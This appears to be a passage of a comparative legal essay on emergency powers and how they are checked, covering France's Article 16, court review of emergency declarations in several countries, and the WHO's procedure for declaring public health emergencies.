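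The judges treated measures taken under Article 16 differently depending on their subject. Article 34 of the constitution lists the matters on which parliament legislates, and Article 37 leaves the rest to government regulation. While Article 16 is in force, the president can act in both areas. A measure on an Article 34 matter counts as legislation, which an administrative court has no jurisdiction to review. The challenge to the decision of 3 May failed because that decision created a new kind of court and set its criminal procedure, both Article 34 matters. The ruling implies that an administrative court could review a measure on an Article 37 matter like any other regulation.

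This division follows the ordinary boundary between laws and regulations, but it is awkward in an emergency. Article 34 covers civil liberties, crimes and criminal procedure, so the court will not review the measures most likely to put someone in prison, though it could presumably review a minor administrative rule. The boundary of the *acte de gouvernement* is less fixed than the ruling may suggest. In a 2024 case, also in Guillaumin's collection, the European Court of Human Rights observed that French law has no precise definition of such acts and that the doctrine can change over time. But that case concerned relations with Algeria after the war, and the European judges accepted the French courts' refusal to rule.

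### The 2008 amendment, applied to 1961

In July 2008, Parliament added a second review of the conditions as part of a large constitutional reform. According to *Cinquante ans d'évolution constitutionnelle en France*, the reform aimed, among other things, to define and control executive power better. Once the president has exercised the powers for 30 days, the president of either chamber, 60 deputies or 60 senators may ask the Constitutional Council whether the conditions still hold. At 60 days the Council must examine the question without being asked, and it may do so again at any time after that. It publishes its opinion as quickly as possible. Because this is an opinion and not a decision, the powers do not end if the Council finds that the conditions no longer hold.

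The amendment partly fills the gap the Council found in September 1961, when it said the constitution gave it no authority to answer parliament. The threshold of sixty deputies is also low, at about a tenth of the National Assembly. The same number can refer a newly passed law to the Council, a right that opposition members have used heavily since they gained it in 1974.

Under the amended text, the events of 1961 would have met the timetable like this:

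| Date in 1961 | Days since invocation | Situation | What the amendment would have added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 April | 3 | Putsch over | Nothing |
| 4 May | 11 | Ten of the 16 decisions issued | Nothing |
| 23 May | 30 | Parliament in ordinary session | Legislators could ask the Council |
| 22 June | 60 | Fourteen of the 16 decisions issued | The Council would have to examine the conditions |
| 29 September | 159 | De Gaulle gives up the powers | The Council could have looked again at any time since June |

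It is uncertain whether 60 deputies would have asked in May. Seventy-two signed the censure motion in September, but by then the quarrel over farming and parliament's rights had angered many of them. The Council would have carried out its June examination in any case, and the result would have depended on which wording it used. It would have struggled to explain how the public authorities were interrupted, as the constitution's text requires, while parliament was passing laws. If it had used its own phrase from April instead, it could have cited terrorism and said that the conditions still held.

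If the Council had said no and de Gaulle had complied at once, the powers would have ended 99 days earlier. That would have been a gain, but by then he had issued all but two of his decisions, and one of those two only extended an earlier measure. The amendment limits how long a president keeps the powers more than it limits what he does with them.

### Whether a published opinion can restrain a president

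A president can ignore the Council, but Chevallier argued that defying a published negative opinion would be "morally and politically impossible". The argument has some merit. Civil servants and soldiers would have to decide whether to carry out orders that the Council had publicly said lacked a basis. Parliament, which would be sitting, can now remove a president for a grave breach of duty by a two-thirds vote, and a negative opinion would strengthen the case for removal. Chevallier also thought that unrest in parliament had influenced de Gaulle's decision to stop using Article 16 in September 1961, though any such influence was slow to take effect.

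Events soon cast doubt on the word "impossible". In the autumn of 1962 de Gaulle put direct presidential elections to a referendum under Article 11, bypassing the parliamentary stage that constitutional amendments normally require. The Council told him of its "absolute hostility" by seven votes to two, according to the Association Henri Capitant's *Revue de droit bilingue* (2022). He held the referendum anyway and won, and the Council then ruled that it had no power to review a law adopted by the people. The comparison with Article 16 is imperfect, because the law did not require the Council to publish its 1962 opinion, and the referendum gave de Gaulle a way to win public approval that Article 16 does not provide. But it suggests that a popular president can safely ignore the Council. The argument over Article 11 continues. *Révision de la Constitution* (Barbarit, 2026) reports that in November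 2026, 110 constitutional scholars publicly reminded Marine Le Pen and Jean-Luc Mélenchon that they could not amend the constitution this way.

A president might also consult the Council and the others only as a formality, or not at all. La Grande Conversation's *Ce que la dissolution nous apprend de la Ve République* (2025) notes that the constitution sets no penalty for skipping the consultations required before dissolving the National Assembly. Article 16 sets none either, and after Rubin de Servens an administrative court would probably refuse to hear a complaint about the omission.

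The Council gives its first opinion before the powers begin and parliament meets throughout, so another objection from critics, that the first 30 days are unchecked, is a little too strong. But the dates from 1961 support the worry behind it. De Gaulle had issued eight of his 16 decisions by 27 April, so even a review after one week would have come too late for half of them. Chevallier suggested also publishing the Council's opinions on the individual measures, which would help more in those early days. Parliament could do this by changing the law on the Council, without amending the constitution.

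The president of the Republic and the presidents of the two chambers each appoint three members of the Council for a single nine-year term. The head of state also chooses the Council's president, according to Vie publique (2016). Since 2008, parliamentary committees have been able to block the head of state's nominees by a three-fifths vote. In February 2025, Emmanuel Macron nominated Richard Ferrand, his former ally in parliament, to lead the Council. Of the 97 committee members who cast valid votes, 58 opposed Ferrand, one fewer than needed to block him.

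Article 56 also makes former presidents of the Republic members of the Council for life (*Constitution du 4 octobre 1958 (extraits)*). A former president could be biased for or against the successor whose emergency he judges. Vincent Auriol, a former president, came back to take his seat during the 1962 dispute with de Gaulle. A more serious conflict of interest arose in 1961, when one man was both a member of the Council and the head of the new High Military Tribunal. Tribune socialiste (1961), a left-wing weekly, complained that he had helped approve both the use of Article 16 and the creation of the tribunal he then headed.

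Speculation about a second use returns whenever French politics becomes tense. In June 2024, after Macron had dissolved the National Assembly, the *Journal du Dimanche* reported that he might invoke the article, according to Nouveau Monde's *Danger article 16* (2024), but he did not. In September 2026, infopremière, a small news site, asked in *Macron pourrait-il invoquer la menace qui pèse sur la France* (2026) whether he might use foreign threats to disrupt the 2027 presidential election.

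Mélenchon's party, La France insoumise, has tabled an amendment to repeal the article, arguing in the text published by the Assemblée nationale that the checks on these powers are nonexistent. That overlooks the published opinions and the review at 60 days, though neither can stop a president. Chevallier hinted at the better argument against repeal when he imagined a nuclear strike that destroyed the country's institutions. A surviving president would act whatever the constitution allowed, so repeal might remove the duty to consult and to publish reasons without removing the temptation to act. But without Article 16 a president could not claim constitutional authority, and officials would find it easier to refuse his orders in a crisis like that of summer 1961, when the government and parliament were both functioning.

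## Courts that ask whether the emergency is real

The French judges in Rubin de Servens would not consider whether the conditions for emergency powers had existed. Many courts have done the same. Others have heard witnesses, called for expert evidence and concluded that there was no emergency. How closely a court examines the emergency depends partly on the wording of the rule and partly on how much the judges trust the government. Courts mostly deal with false alarms, because when a government fails to declare a real emergency, there is usually no decision to challenge.

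### Refusing to look

On 1 May 1930 the Governor-General of India, Lord Irwin, issued an ordinance that moved the trial of Bhagat Singh and other revolutionaries from the ordinary courts to a special tribunal. A statute let him make such ordinances "in cases of emergency". The tribunal sentenced Singh and two others to death in October. Their lawyers asked the Privy Council, the British Empire's highest court, for permission to appeal, arguing that there was no emergency.

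The Privy Council refused in February 1931. Lord Dunedin reasoned that "emergency" has no exact definition, that someone must judge whether a situation calls for drastic action, and that this could only be the Governor-General. On this reading, the words "in cases of emergency" placed no limit on the Governor-General that a court could enforce. The judges considered no evidence about conditions in India, and the authorities hanged the three men in March. Dunedin was right that someone has to judge first and that it can hardly be a court, but that doesn't rule out checking afterwards whether the Governor-General had any grounds.

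Some legislatures have barred courts from deciding whether an emergency is real. Canada's War Measures Act of 1914 made the government's proclamation "conclusive evidence" of war, invasion or insurrection. The Federal Court of Appeal's *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026) explains that this left judges powerless to review the use of the Act. In Colombia, judges imposed a similar limit on themselves. Before the 1991 constitution, the Supreme Court treated declarations of emergency as political acts and checked only their form, according to the Corte Constitucional de Colombia's *Sentencia C-075 de 2026* (2026).

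Under the political question doctrine, American courts decline to decide issues that the constitution assigns to another branch of government, or for which there is no workable legal standard. An early case on emergencies, *Martin v. Mott* (1827), concerned a militiaman who had ignored a call-up in the War of 1812. The Supreme Court held that the president alone decides whether an invasion or the danger of one has arisen, and that his decision binds everyone else. The Court mainly worried that an army could not function if each soldier could demand proof before obeying. That concern is a good reason for soldiers to obey at once, but a weaker reason for judges to refuse to review the president's decision months later.

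### Deferring to the government

Courts that are willing to review whether an emergency is real have often deferred to the government. Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026) describes "reflexive deference" as the norm in common law countries. A famous example is *Liversidge v Anderson* (1942), in which a wartime regulation let the British Home Secretary detain anyone he had "reasonable cause to believe" was dangerous. Most of the judges held that it was enough for him to think he had reasonable cause. Lord Atkin dissented, saying the regulation required actual grounds, and later judges accepted his view.

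The Belmarsh case, named after a London prison, arose from Britain's response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The government wanted to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial when it could not deport them. The European Convention on Human Rights forbids this, but Article 15 lets a state suspend some of its obligations in a "public emergency threatening the life of the nation". Britain declared such an emergency in November 2001 and was the only European state to do so.

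When the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled in December 2004, eight of the nine judges accepted that there was an emergency, some with obvious doubts. Lord Bingham said the question was largely political and that the judgment of ministers and Parliament deserved great weight. A specialist tribunal had examined secret intelligence and agreed with the government, but the Lords did not see that material because the Attorney General declined to ask them to read it.

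Lord Hoffmann disagreed. He accepted that terrorists might kill many people, but thought this would not threaten the nation's institutions or its existence as a civil community. He objected mainly to how the others read "the life of the nation", so the secret intelligence would probably not have changed his mind.

The government still lost, because the judges examined its response much more closely than the emergency itself. Seven judges concluded that detaining only foreigners was disproportionate or discriminatory, since the scheme left free British suspects who could pose the same threat. Lord Hoffmann also ruled against the government, but only because he saw no emergency. By eight votes to one, the Lords quashed the order suspending the Convention right and declared the detention law incompatible with the Convention. Such a declaration does not strike down a British statute, so the detention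 powers remained until March 2005, when Parliament replaced them with control orders, which restricted suspects outside prison.

The case reached the European Court of Human Rights in 2009. Like the Lords, the court accepted that Britain faced an emergency but found the detention disproportionate. It gives governments a "margin of appreciation", meaning some latitude in judging whether an emergency exists, because they are closer to events than judges in Strasbourg.

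In the Greek Case, the European Commission of Human Rights made a rare finding that no emergency existed. Army officers had seized power in Athens on 21 April 1967, claiming to have forestalled a communist takeover. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands complained to the Commission, which examined cases before the court did. After a panel of its members heard dozens of witnesses, the Commission found in November 1969, by ten votes to five, that there had been no emergency on the day of the coup. For an emergency to exist, the danger had to be actual or imminent, affect the whole nation, threaten organised life and be beyond the reach of normal measures. The government had not shown that a communist takeover was imminent or that the police could not cope with the unrest.

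Greece left the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the Convention, in December 1969, and the officers ruled until 1974. The Commission could have applied the same doctrine of deference that was available to judges in later cases. But it had collected its own evidence, and the government before it had come to power through the event it called an emergency. Judges are presumably less willing to tell an elected government that the threat it claims is not real.

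### Ruling on the statute instead

A court can also rule against the government without deciding whether the emergency is real. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the US Supreme Court considered tariffs that President Trump had imposed under a 1977 statute on economic emergencies. He had declared emergencies over drug trafficking in early 2025 and over trade deficits that April. The statute requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat", but the United States had run trade deficits for decades.

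The justices avoided that question. On 20 February 2026 they held, six to three, that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. The evidence about drugs and deficits did not affect the result. The ruling ended the tariffs under that statute but left the declarations of emergency in place. Trump announced a new global tariff the same day under a different law, which requires a large and serious balance-of-payments deficit.

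In the National Guard litigation of 2025, the Supreme Court's Illinois ruling relied mainly on the meaning of "regular forces", after lower courts had assessed the facts, while in the Oregon case the facts were central throughout. The administration called up 200 members of the Oregon Guard on 28 September 2025 to protect an immigration building in Portland, which Trump had called "war ravaged". Six days later Judge Karin Immergut, a Trump appointee, blocked the deployment. She accepted that the president deserved great deference, but found his assessment "untethered to the facts". Police records and testimony indicated that the protests had been small and mostly calm in the weeks before the call-up.

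Two of three appeal judges sided with the president on 20 October. They thought he could rely on more serious disorder from earlier in the summer, whereas Immergut had concentrated on September. The statute does not say how recent the disorder must be. A larger panel set their order aside. After a three-day trial, Immergut issued a permanent injunction on 7 November, 40 days after the call-up. At the end of December, a week after losing in the Illinois case, Trump announced that he was withdrawing the Guard from Portland, Chicago and Los Angeles.

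### The Philippines: any citizen, thirty days

Under the 1987 constitution of the Philippines, any citizen may ask the Supreme Court to review whether a declaration of martial law has a sufficient factual basis, and the court must decide within 30 days of the filing. The drafters included these rules because Ferdinand Marcos had imposed martial law in 1972 and the court had not stopped him. They also limited martial law to an invasion or rebellion in which public safety requires it, and to 60 days unless Congress extends it.

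President Rodrigo Duterte declared martial law across the southern island of Mindanao on 23 May 2017, after Islamist militants attacked the city of Marawi. The Supreme Court of the Philippines records that he reported to Congress two days later and that both houses passed resolutions of support. Opposition members of Congress, led by Edcel Lagman, filed a petition on 5 June. The court ruled in *Lagman v. Medialdea* on 4 July, 42 days after the declaration and one day before the court's deadline. Eleven of the 15 justices upheld martial law in full. Three would have confined it to part of Mindanao, and one would have struck it down.

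The Supreme Court of the Philippines had the president's report, briefings from defence officials and the petitioners' objections, which relied heavily on news articles. It adopted a modest test, and when the petitioners asked it to reconsider, it replied that the constitution requires a sufficient factual basis and that accuracy would be a higher standard. Del Castillo's majority opinion, *822 Phil. 181*, adds that judges should look at all the facts together instead of one by one. Some of the facts may turn out to be wrong, because a president acting urgently cannot verify every report.

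With fighting under way in Marawi, the court would probably have found a rebellion under any test. The harder question was whether the rebellion justified martial law across an island of more than 20 million people, and the test did little to help the petitioners argue that it didn't. Congress extended martial law three times, until the end of 2019. The Supreme Court of the Philippines upheld the second extension in *G.R. No. 235935* (2018), where one justice complained in a separate opinion that the majority had listed the government's allegations and then deferred to it without applying any further test. The standard may be low because judges with a month to rule cannot investigate much themselves.

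### South Korea: a trial of the president

South Korea's Constitutional Court had more time and a fuller record. It ruled on 4 April 2025, four months after President Yoon declared martial law, which the National Assembly had voted down within hours. The case was an impeachment trial, so the eight justices had to decide whether Yoon had broken the law gravely enough to lose his office. They held 11 hearings and heard from Yoon and 16 witnesses, including military commanders.

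The court first held that it could review a declaration of martial law, even though this was a highly political act, and then judged the facts. The constitution allows martial law only in a war, an armed conflict or a comparable national emergency, when the president needs military force to meet a military necessity or keep public order. Yoon pointed to repeated impeachments by the opposition, budget cuts and suspicions of election fraud. The justices accepted that he may have felt a heavy responsibility, but found that these were political disputes he could have handled by ordinary means. He had also described the declaration as a warning to the public, and the court said the constitution does not allow martial law for that purpose.

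The decision was unanimous and removed him at once. The judges had no secret intelligence to weigh, since people could see that the country was at peace and the courts and parliament were working. The case is therefore a poor guide to how the same judges would treat a claim about something hidden, such as a secret North Korean plot.

### Canada: two courts against an inquiry

In Canada, the courts and an official inquiry disagreed about the same emergency declaration. The Emergencies Act of 1988 replaced the War Measures Act and its "conclusive evidence" clause. The original bill let the cabinet act when it was "of the opinion" that an emergency existed. Parliament changed this to require a belief on "reasonable grounds", and the minister responsible said the new wording would allow people to challenge a declaration in court.

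The cabinet must have reasonable grounds to believe two main things. The first is that there are "threats to the security of Canada", a phrase the Act borrows from the statute governing the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS). In this case the phrase meant serious violence, or the threat of it, for a political or similar purpose. The second is that there is a national emergency, which exists only if no other Canadian law can deal with the situation effectively.

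The Emergencies Act requires an inquiry after each use. The Public Order Emergency Commission's *Report of the Public Inquiry into the 2022 Public Order Emergency* (2023) appeared on 17 February 2023, a year after the declaration over the trucker protests. Commissioner Paul Rouleau, a judge, concluded "with reluctance" that the government had met the very high threshold for invoking the Act, according to CTV News' *Trudeau met threshold to invoke Emergencies Act, commission finds*. He did not find the factual basis overwhelming and thought reasonable and informed people could reach a different conclusion, as CPAC's *The Commission's Report* (2023) quotes him.

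Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court did reach a different conclusion in January 2024, and three appeal judges unanimously agreed with him on 16 January 2026. They had the government's official explanation, redacted minutes of ministers' meetings and part of the evidence from the inquiry. Several items in the Federal Court of Appeal's account hurt the government:

- The director of CSIS told the inquiry that his service had never assessed the protests as a threat to the security of Canada, although he had in the end supported using the Act.
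- On the day of the declaration, the country's top civil servant requested another threat assessment. Nobody completed one before the prime minister decided.
- Her memorandum recommending the Act discussed no specific risk of serious violence. It argued that the legal definition was met, and warned that this conclusion "may be vulnerable to challenge".
- The one clear case of threatened serious violence was at a border blockade in Coutts, Alberta, where police had seized 14 firearms and arrested eleven people under ordinary criminal law.

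The judges disagreed with Rouleau largely about law. He thought that words such as "threat" and "serious" left room for reasonable people to differ. The judges replied that Parliament had supplied a definition, and that blocking trade, however costly, is not serious violence. They said a court can assess objectively whether the legal conditions are met, but the cabinet deserves wide latitude in deciding whether to use the Act once they are. Mosley wrote that the government would have met the test if Parliament had left "threats to the security of Canada" undefined. The courts read the condition narrowly and then found too little evidence to satisfy it.

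The government's main complaint is about hindsight. Mosley admitted that he was revisiting the events with a fuller record, and that he might have agreed to use the Act had he been at the cabinet table. In its brief to the appeal court, the Attorney General of Canada (2024) argued that Mosley had made his own findings and measured the cabinet's decision against them. The appeal judges agreed that the right question was whether the cabinet had reasonable grounds at the time, but held that it did not have them. That seems a good answer on the threat of violence, because the cabinet already had the CSIS assessment and the prime minister had the memorandum. The complaint is stronger on the risk of new blockades, because ministers had to predict what would happen and the judges already knew.

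The rulings declared the proclamation unlawful, but the government had already ended the emergency after nine days. The Supreme Court of Canada agreed on 22 October 2026 to hear the government's appeal, according to its docket for *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026). The filing deadlines run into May 2027, so the final decision will come more than five years after the declaration.

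### Colombia: review that nobody has to request

A Colombian president must send every emergency decree to the Constitutional Court the day after issuing it. If he doesn't, the court reviews it anyway. Citizens can submit arguments, and the Procurador General, an independent official who oversees public administration, gives an opinion. The court checks formalities first, and has struck down decrees because a minister's signature was missing. It then asks whether the facts are real, new and grave, and whether ordinary powers would be enough.

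President Gustavo Petro's government declared an economic emergency on 22 December 2025, after Congress refused to pass a law raising 16.3 trillion pesos for the 2026 budget. The declaration, Decree 1390, let the president issue decrees with the force of law for 30 days, and he used it to impose taxes.

The court suspended the decree on 29 January 2026 while it considered the case, with two judges dissenting (Corte Constitucional de Colombia, *Comunicado 01*, 2026). Press reports called this the first such suspension of an economic emergency (Colombia One, *Colombia's Constitutional Court Temporarily Halts Petro's Economic Emergency*, 2026). The emergency's 30 days had already run out, but its taxes were still in effect. Sur's *El ocaso del principio de legalidad* objected that no law gave the court power to suspend an emergency decree. The objection deserves some weight, since a court that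 enforces limits on others should be able to point to its own authority. Without the suspension, however, the government could have kept collecting the taxes until the final ruling.

That ruling came on 9 April 2026, 108 days after the declaration. The government had listed eight facts, and the Corte Constitucional de Colombia tested each of them:

| Fact the government cited | Why the court rejected it |
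|---|---|
| Court orders to raise health funding | The orders dated back to 2012 |
| Worsening security | This belongs to a different kind of emergency, for internal unrest |
| Congress's refusal to pass finance laws | A legislature may always say no |
| Floods and other disasters | A known, recurring risk already under a disaster declaration |
| Unpaid court judgments | They had built up gradually |
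| Overdue subsidies and contracts | They were permanent, known expenses |
| Limits on borrowing | They followed from existing fiscal rules and normal markets |
| Shortage of cash in the treasury | The claim was general and speculative, and repeated the point about Congress |

The judges had asked outside experts, including former finance ministers, for evidence. Most described the problems as old and predictable. One calculated that the expenses cited came to only 2.87 percent of the national budget. Another accepted that the treasury had been short of cash in August, but pointed to reports that its position had improved markedly by January. Because the facts did not meet the first test, the court did not consider how grave the crisis was.

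The government had argued that the eight facts formed a single crisis and made sense only together, which is how the Philippine court would have considered them. Several ordinary pressures can add up to an extraordinary one, so testing them separately risks a mistake. The risk looks small here because most of the facts were not new, and eight foreseeable problems arriving together are usually foreseeable too. Health funding was a closer question. The Procurador would have upheld the emergency for that purpose alone, because the latest order arrived after Congress had passed the budget. The court had issued the orders itself, so it was a less detached judge of whether they had taken the government by surprise.

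The vote was six to two, according to The Rio Times (2026), and Petro said that the judges wanted to "strangle" his government. The Corte Constitucional de Colombia later struck down the tax decree, Decree 1474, because the emergency declaration it relied on was no longer in force. However, the court allowed the next emergency, Decree 150 of 2026, with conditions, and then reviewed the measures issued under it, according to a notice from the Corte Constitucional de Colombia (2026).

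### What judges can know, and what a late ruling can do

Governments commonly argue that judges lack the expertise and the secret information to second-guess them. The argument is strongest in a case like Belmarsh, where the danger was a future attack and much of the evidence came from spies. It is weaker for a street protest, a budget deficit or a quarrel with parliament, where most of the facts are public. Judges can also obtain some of the expertise and information they lack. The Colombian court consulted economists, and the British tribunal read the secret material even though the Lords did not.

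The Canadian inquiry offers some support for the government's side. Rouleau could question ministers and hear intelligence officials in private, and he found for the government, while the courts worked from redacted minutes and found against it. But neither he nor the judges suggested that a secret fact explained the difference, and he was hesitant in his reasons.

Judges also tend to arrive late:

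| Case | From declaration to judgment | Powers still in use at judgment? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhagat Singh | About 10 months | Ordinance expired, death sentences pending | None |
| Greek Case | 2 years 6 months | Yes | Greece left the Council of Europe |
| Belmarsh | 3 years 1 month | Yes | Parliament replaced the detention scheme |
| Tariffs | About 10 months (trade) and a year (drugs) | Yes | Tariffs ended, declarations stayed |
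| Illinois | 5 days to first order, 80 to Supreme Court | Yes | Deployment blocked |
| Oregon | 6 days to first order, 40 to final one | Yes | Deployment blocked |
| Philippines | 42 days | Yes | Martial law continued |
| South Korea | 4 months | No, ended after six hours | President removed |
| Canada | Nearly 2 years, then nearly 4 on appeal | No, ended after nine days | Declaration ruled unlawful |
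| Colombia | 38 days to suspension, 108 to ruling | Declaration expired, taxes suspended | Declaration and taxes struck down |

A late ruling can still influence the next declaration. After the Canadian appeal, the head of the civil liberties group that had sued said the decision provided "some guardrails", according to Global News. Future ministers can learn from it that economic damage alone does not justify a declaration, and that they should get a proper threat assessment before they act. The 2022 memorandum shows that officials think about the courts beforehand, but the prime minister still went ahead after reading that the legal case was vulnerable.

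Colombia's record is mixed too. Petro's government lost a case in 2023 over an emergency in the region of La Guajira, yet it declared another on weak grounds two years later. Nobody can count the declarations that governments considered and dropped for fear of losing in court, so the evidence probably understates how much rulings deter them. Rulings seem to deter more when the government loses something by them. Yoon was removed from office and Petro lost his emergency taxes, whereas the Canadian government has so far faced few consequences beyond losing the case.

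Deterrence can also go too far. According to CP24's *Lower courts' reasoning 'neuters' Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026), the Canadian government told the Supreme Court that the lower courts' approach "neuters the Act" and would hamper its response to future crises. If ministers expect judges to punish an honest mistake, they may hesitate in a real emergency, and no court will review their failure to declare one. A test of reasonable grounds reduces that risk, because a government can be wrong about the emergency and still win if it had evidence at the time.

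## An expert committee that advises one official: the World Health Organization

The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, consults experts near the start of an emergency, whereas judges usually examine one afterward and have to rely on other people's expertise. The WHO's director-general can declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), an alert about a disease or other health threat that may cross borders, and normally asks a committee of outside specialists first. Their opinion doesn't bind him, just as the Constitutional Council's opinion doesn't bind a French president.

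The rules are in the International Health Regulations, a binding instrument with 197 parties. Governments rewrote it in 2005, after the SARS outbreak of 2003, and amended it in 2024. A declaration gives the director-general little power. He can issue temporary recommendations, which governments are free to ignore and which expire after three months unless he extends them. WHO hopes that a declaration will also bring money and political attention. The director-general has so little to gain that he has no strong reason to invent an emergency. The more likely danger is that governments that stand to lose trade and tourists will press him not to declare one.

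### How an outbreak reaches Geneva

A government must use the decision chart in Annex 2 of the Regulations to assess health events on its territory. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reprints the chart's disease lists with the latest changes. A government must report even a single case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza. For cholera, plague, yellow fever, Ebola and some other diseases, it must always work through the chart's four questions. It must do the same for any other event of potential international concern, including a cluster of severe respiratory disease with an unknown cause.

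*Global Public Health Security* gives the four questions:

1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international trade or travel?

A government that answers yes to at least two of these questions must notify WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. The threshold is low because notification only starts the process.

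This first step is a form of self-certification by a government that may lose trade if it answers yes. The Regulations partly make up for a government's silence by letting WHO act on reports from other sources and ask the government to verify them. The government must reply within 24 hours. If it turns down WHO's offer to help assess the event and the risk is large enough, WHO "should" (before the 2024 amendments, "may") share what it knows with other countries.

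### What the director-general decides, and with whom

A PHEIC is an extraordinary event that poses a health risk to other states through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. People usually count this as three criteria. None sets a numerical threshold, and the Regulations don't define "extraordinary". The definition also requires the director-general to have "determined" that the event qualifies. An outbreak that meets all three criteria is therefore not legally a PHEIC until he makes that determination.

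Article 12 lists what he must consider:

- information from the affected states
- the Annex 2 chart
- the advice of the Emergency Committee
- scientific principles and the available evidence
- the risks to human health, of international spread, and of interference with international traffic

The article assigns no weights to these factors. If the director-general thinks that a PHEIC is occurring, he consults the affected state. If they agree, he asks the committee for its views on temporary recommendations. If they still disagree after 48 hours, he must ask the committee whether there is a PHEIC before he decides, so the state's objection can delay a declaration but not prevent it. Until 2026, every director-general had convened the committee before declaring, whether or not the affected state agreed.

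Articles 48 and 49 govern the committee. The director-general selects its members for each event, mostly from a roster of experts he appoints, though every state may name one person to the roster. He must consider expertise and geographical balance, and the members should include at least one expert nominated by an affected state. He sends them the agenda, the evidence and any recommendations he proposes. The members elect a chair and write a short report of their views, and the director-general makes the final determination.

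### The pandemic emergency

Since 19 September 2025 there has been a higher level of alert. A director-general who declares a PHEIC must now also determine whether it is a "pandemic emergency". The cause must be a communicable disease, and the event must meet four conditions:

1. It has spread widely to and within several states.
2. It is exceeding the capacity of their health systems.
3. It is causing substantial social or economic disruption.
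4. It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action that involves whole governments and societies.

A high risk is enough for each of the first three, so he can declare a pandemic emergency based on a forecast. The procedure and committee are the same as for an ordinary PHEIC.

What the new label adds is unclear. *What the new "pandemic emergency" concept could mean for global health security* (Wenham, Eccleston-Turner and Upton, 2024) called for more clarity about its meaning. Under the Regulations, the rules on temporary recommendations and on access to medicines apply to any PHEIC. The label may matter more under the Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty that WHO's members adopted in 2025. Important negotiations on that treaty were still unfinished in May 2026, according to *Day Zero* (2026), a statement by the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat. Eleven states,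 including the United States, Germany and Brazil, rejected the 2024 amendments, seven of them because their parliaments had to approve first. A pandemic emergency has no agreed legal standing in a country while its rejection lasts.

Critics had mostly complained that the director-general could only declare a PHEIC or not, with no lower level of alert. A 2021 review of how the Regulations had worked during COVID-19 proposed a warning for events that fall short of a PHEIC but still need an urgent response. Governments later rejected a similar "early action alert". Dolea's *Current practice in implementing the IHR provisions* gave the WHO secretariat's reply that telling governments a committee will meet already works as an alert. This may alert health officials who follow these announcements, but it gives them no instructions.

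### July 2022: declaring against the majority

Mpox, then called monkeypox, had circulated for decades in parts of Africa. In the spring of 2022 it began to spread in Europe and the Americas, mostly among men who have sex with men. An Emergency Committee met on 23 June, when countries had reported 3,040 cases. Eleven members thought the outbreak was not a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), and three thought it was. The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, accepted the majority's advice.

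By the time the committee met again on 21 July, the outbreak had grown several times over. This time nine members were against a declaration and six in favour. Two days later, Tedros became the first director-general to declare a PHEIC without the committee's recommendation. By then there had been more than 16,000 cases in 75 countries and territories, and five deaths.

WHO (2022) published both sides' reasons in its report of the meeting. The supporters thought the outbreak met all three criteria. Cases were rising in more and more countries, and the true number was probably higher. Scientists did not fully understand how the virus was now spreading, and immunity had fallen since the eradication of smallpox, a related disease. Some members also saw a moral duty to use every available tool, because the virus was affecting the same community that HIV had struck first. They expected a declaration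 to attract funding and make it easier to share vaccines fairly.

The opponents noted that WHO's own assessment of the global risk had not changed since June. Most cases were in 12 countries, and case numbers in some of them showed early signs of levelling off. The disease seemed mild, and health workers could still stop it with measures aimed at the group most affected. The opponents also feared that a declaration would increase stigma, especially where homosexuality is a crime, and create unnecessary demand for vaccines.

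Only some of these reasons concern whether the trigger had been met. In their published reasons, the opponents never directly denied that the outbreak met the three criteria, although low severity could count against calling it extraordinary. Much of their case was that declaring an emergency would do harm, and part of the supporters' case was that it would do good. Experts on infectious disease have no special authority on either point. The members who knew how stigma drives patients away from clinics raised a serious problem, but it was more a reason to word the recommendations carefully than to deny that an emergency existed.

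At the press conference, Tedros went through the five factors (WHO 2022). He said that the virus had spread rapidly to new countries, the criteria were met, the committee had reached no consensus, and the science left many unknowns. He also said that the risk was moderate globally and high in Europe, and that the virus had so far interfered little with international traffic. He evidently treated the scientific unknowns as a reason to act.

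Tedros also said that he had acted as a "tie-breaker", although the members had split nine to six. Mike Ryan, who ran WHO's emergencies programme, argued that Tedros was not going against the committee, because it had not reached a consensus. But in June WHO had described a split of eleven to three as a consensus, and the articles on the committee don't say how large a majority has to be. Tedros's better argument was that members don't formally vote but go round the table to see where opinion lies, and that he is responsible for the decision. The Regulations do give him that responsibility, whether or not the members are tied.

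### May 2026: declaring before the committee met

On 17 May 2026 Tedros declared a PHEIC over an epidemic of Ebola disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and Uganda, without first convening a committee. The cause was Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the better-known Zaire type, and no regulator had approved a vaccine or treatment for it. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) sets out the evidence as of 16 May. The DRC's Ituri province had eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Uganda had two confirmed cases in its capital, Kampala, one of them fatal. Both patients had come from the DRC and had no apparent link to each other.

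Tedros considered the event extraordinary largely because the evidence suggested an outbreak much larger than officials had detected. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, there were clusters of deaths in the community, and at least four health workers had died. The cases in Kampala showed that the virus had already crossed a border, and an international response would need coordination. He concluded that the outbreak was a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) but not a pandemic emergency.

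He had first consulted the health ministers of both countries. Three days later, in remarks published by WHO (2026), he said that no director-general had ever declared a PHEIC before convening a committee, and that he had done so because the situation needed urgent action. He relied on the paragraph of Article 12 under which he consults the committee about recommendations once he and the affected states agree that there is a PHEIC. But under another paragraph of the same article, he "shall consider" the committee's advice when he determines whether there is a PHEIC, and on 17 May he had no such advice. The sensible reading is probably that he must weigh the advice if he has it. A lawyer for a government that objected might disagree, but neither affected government objected.

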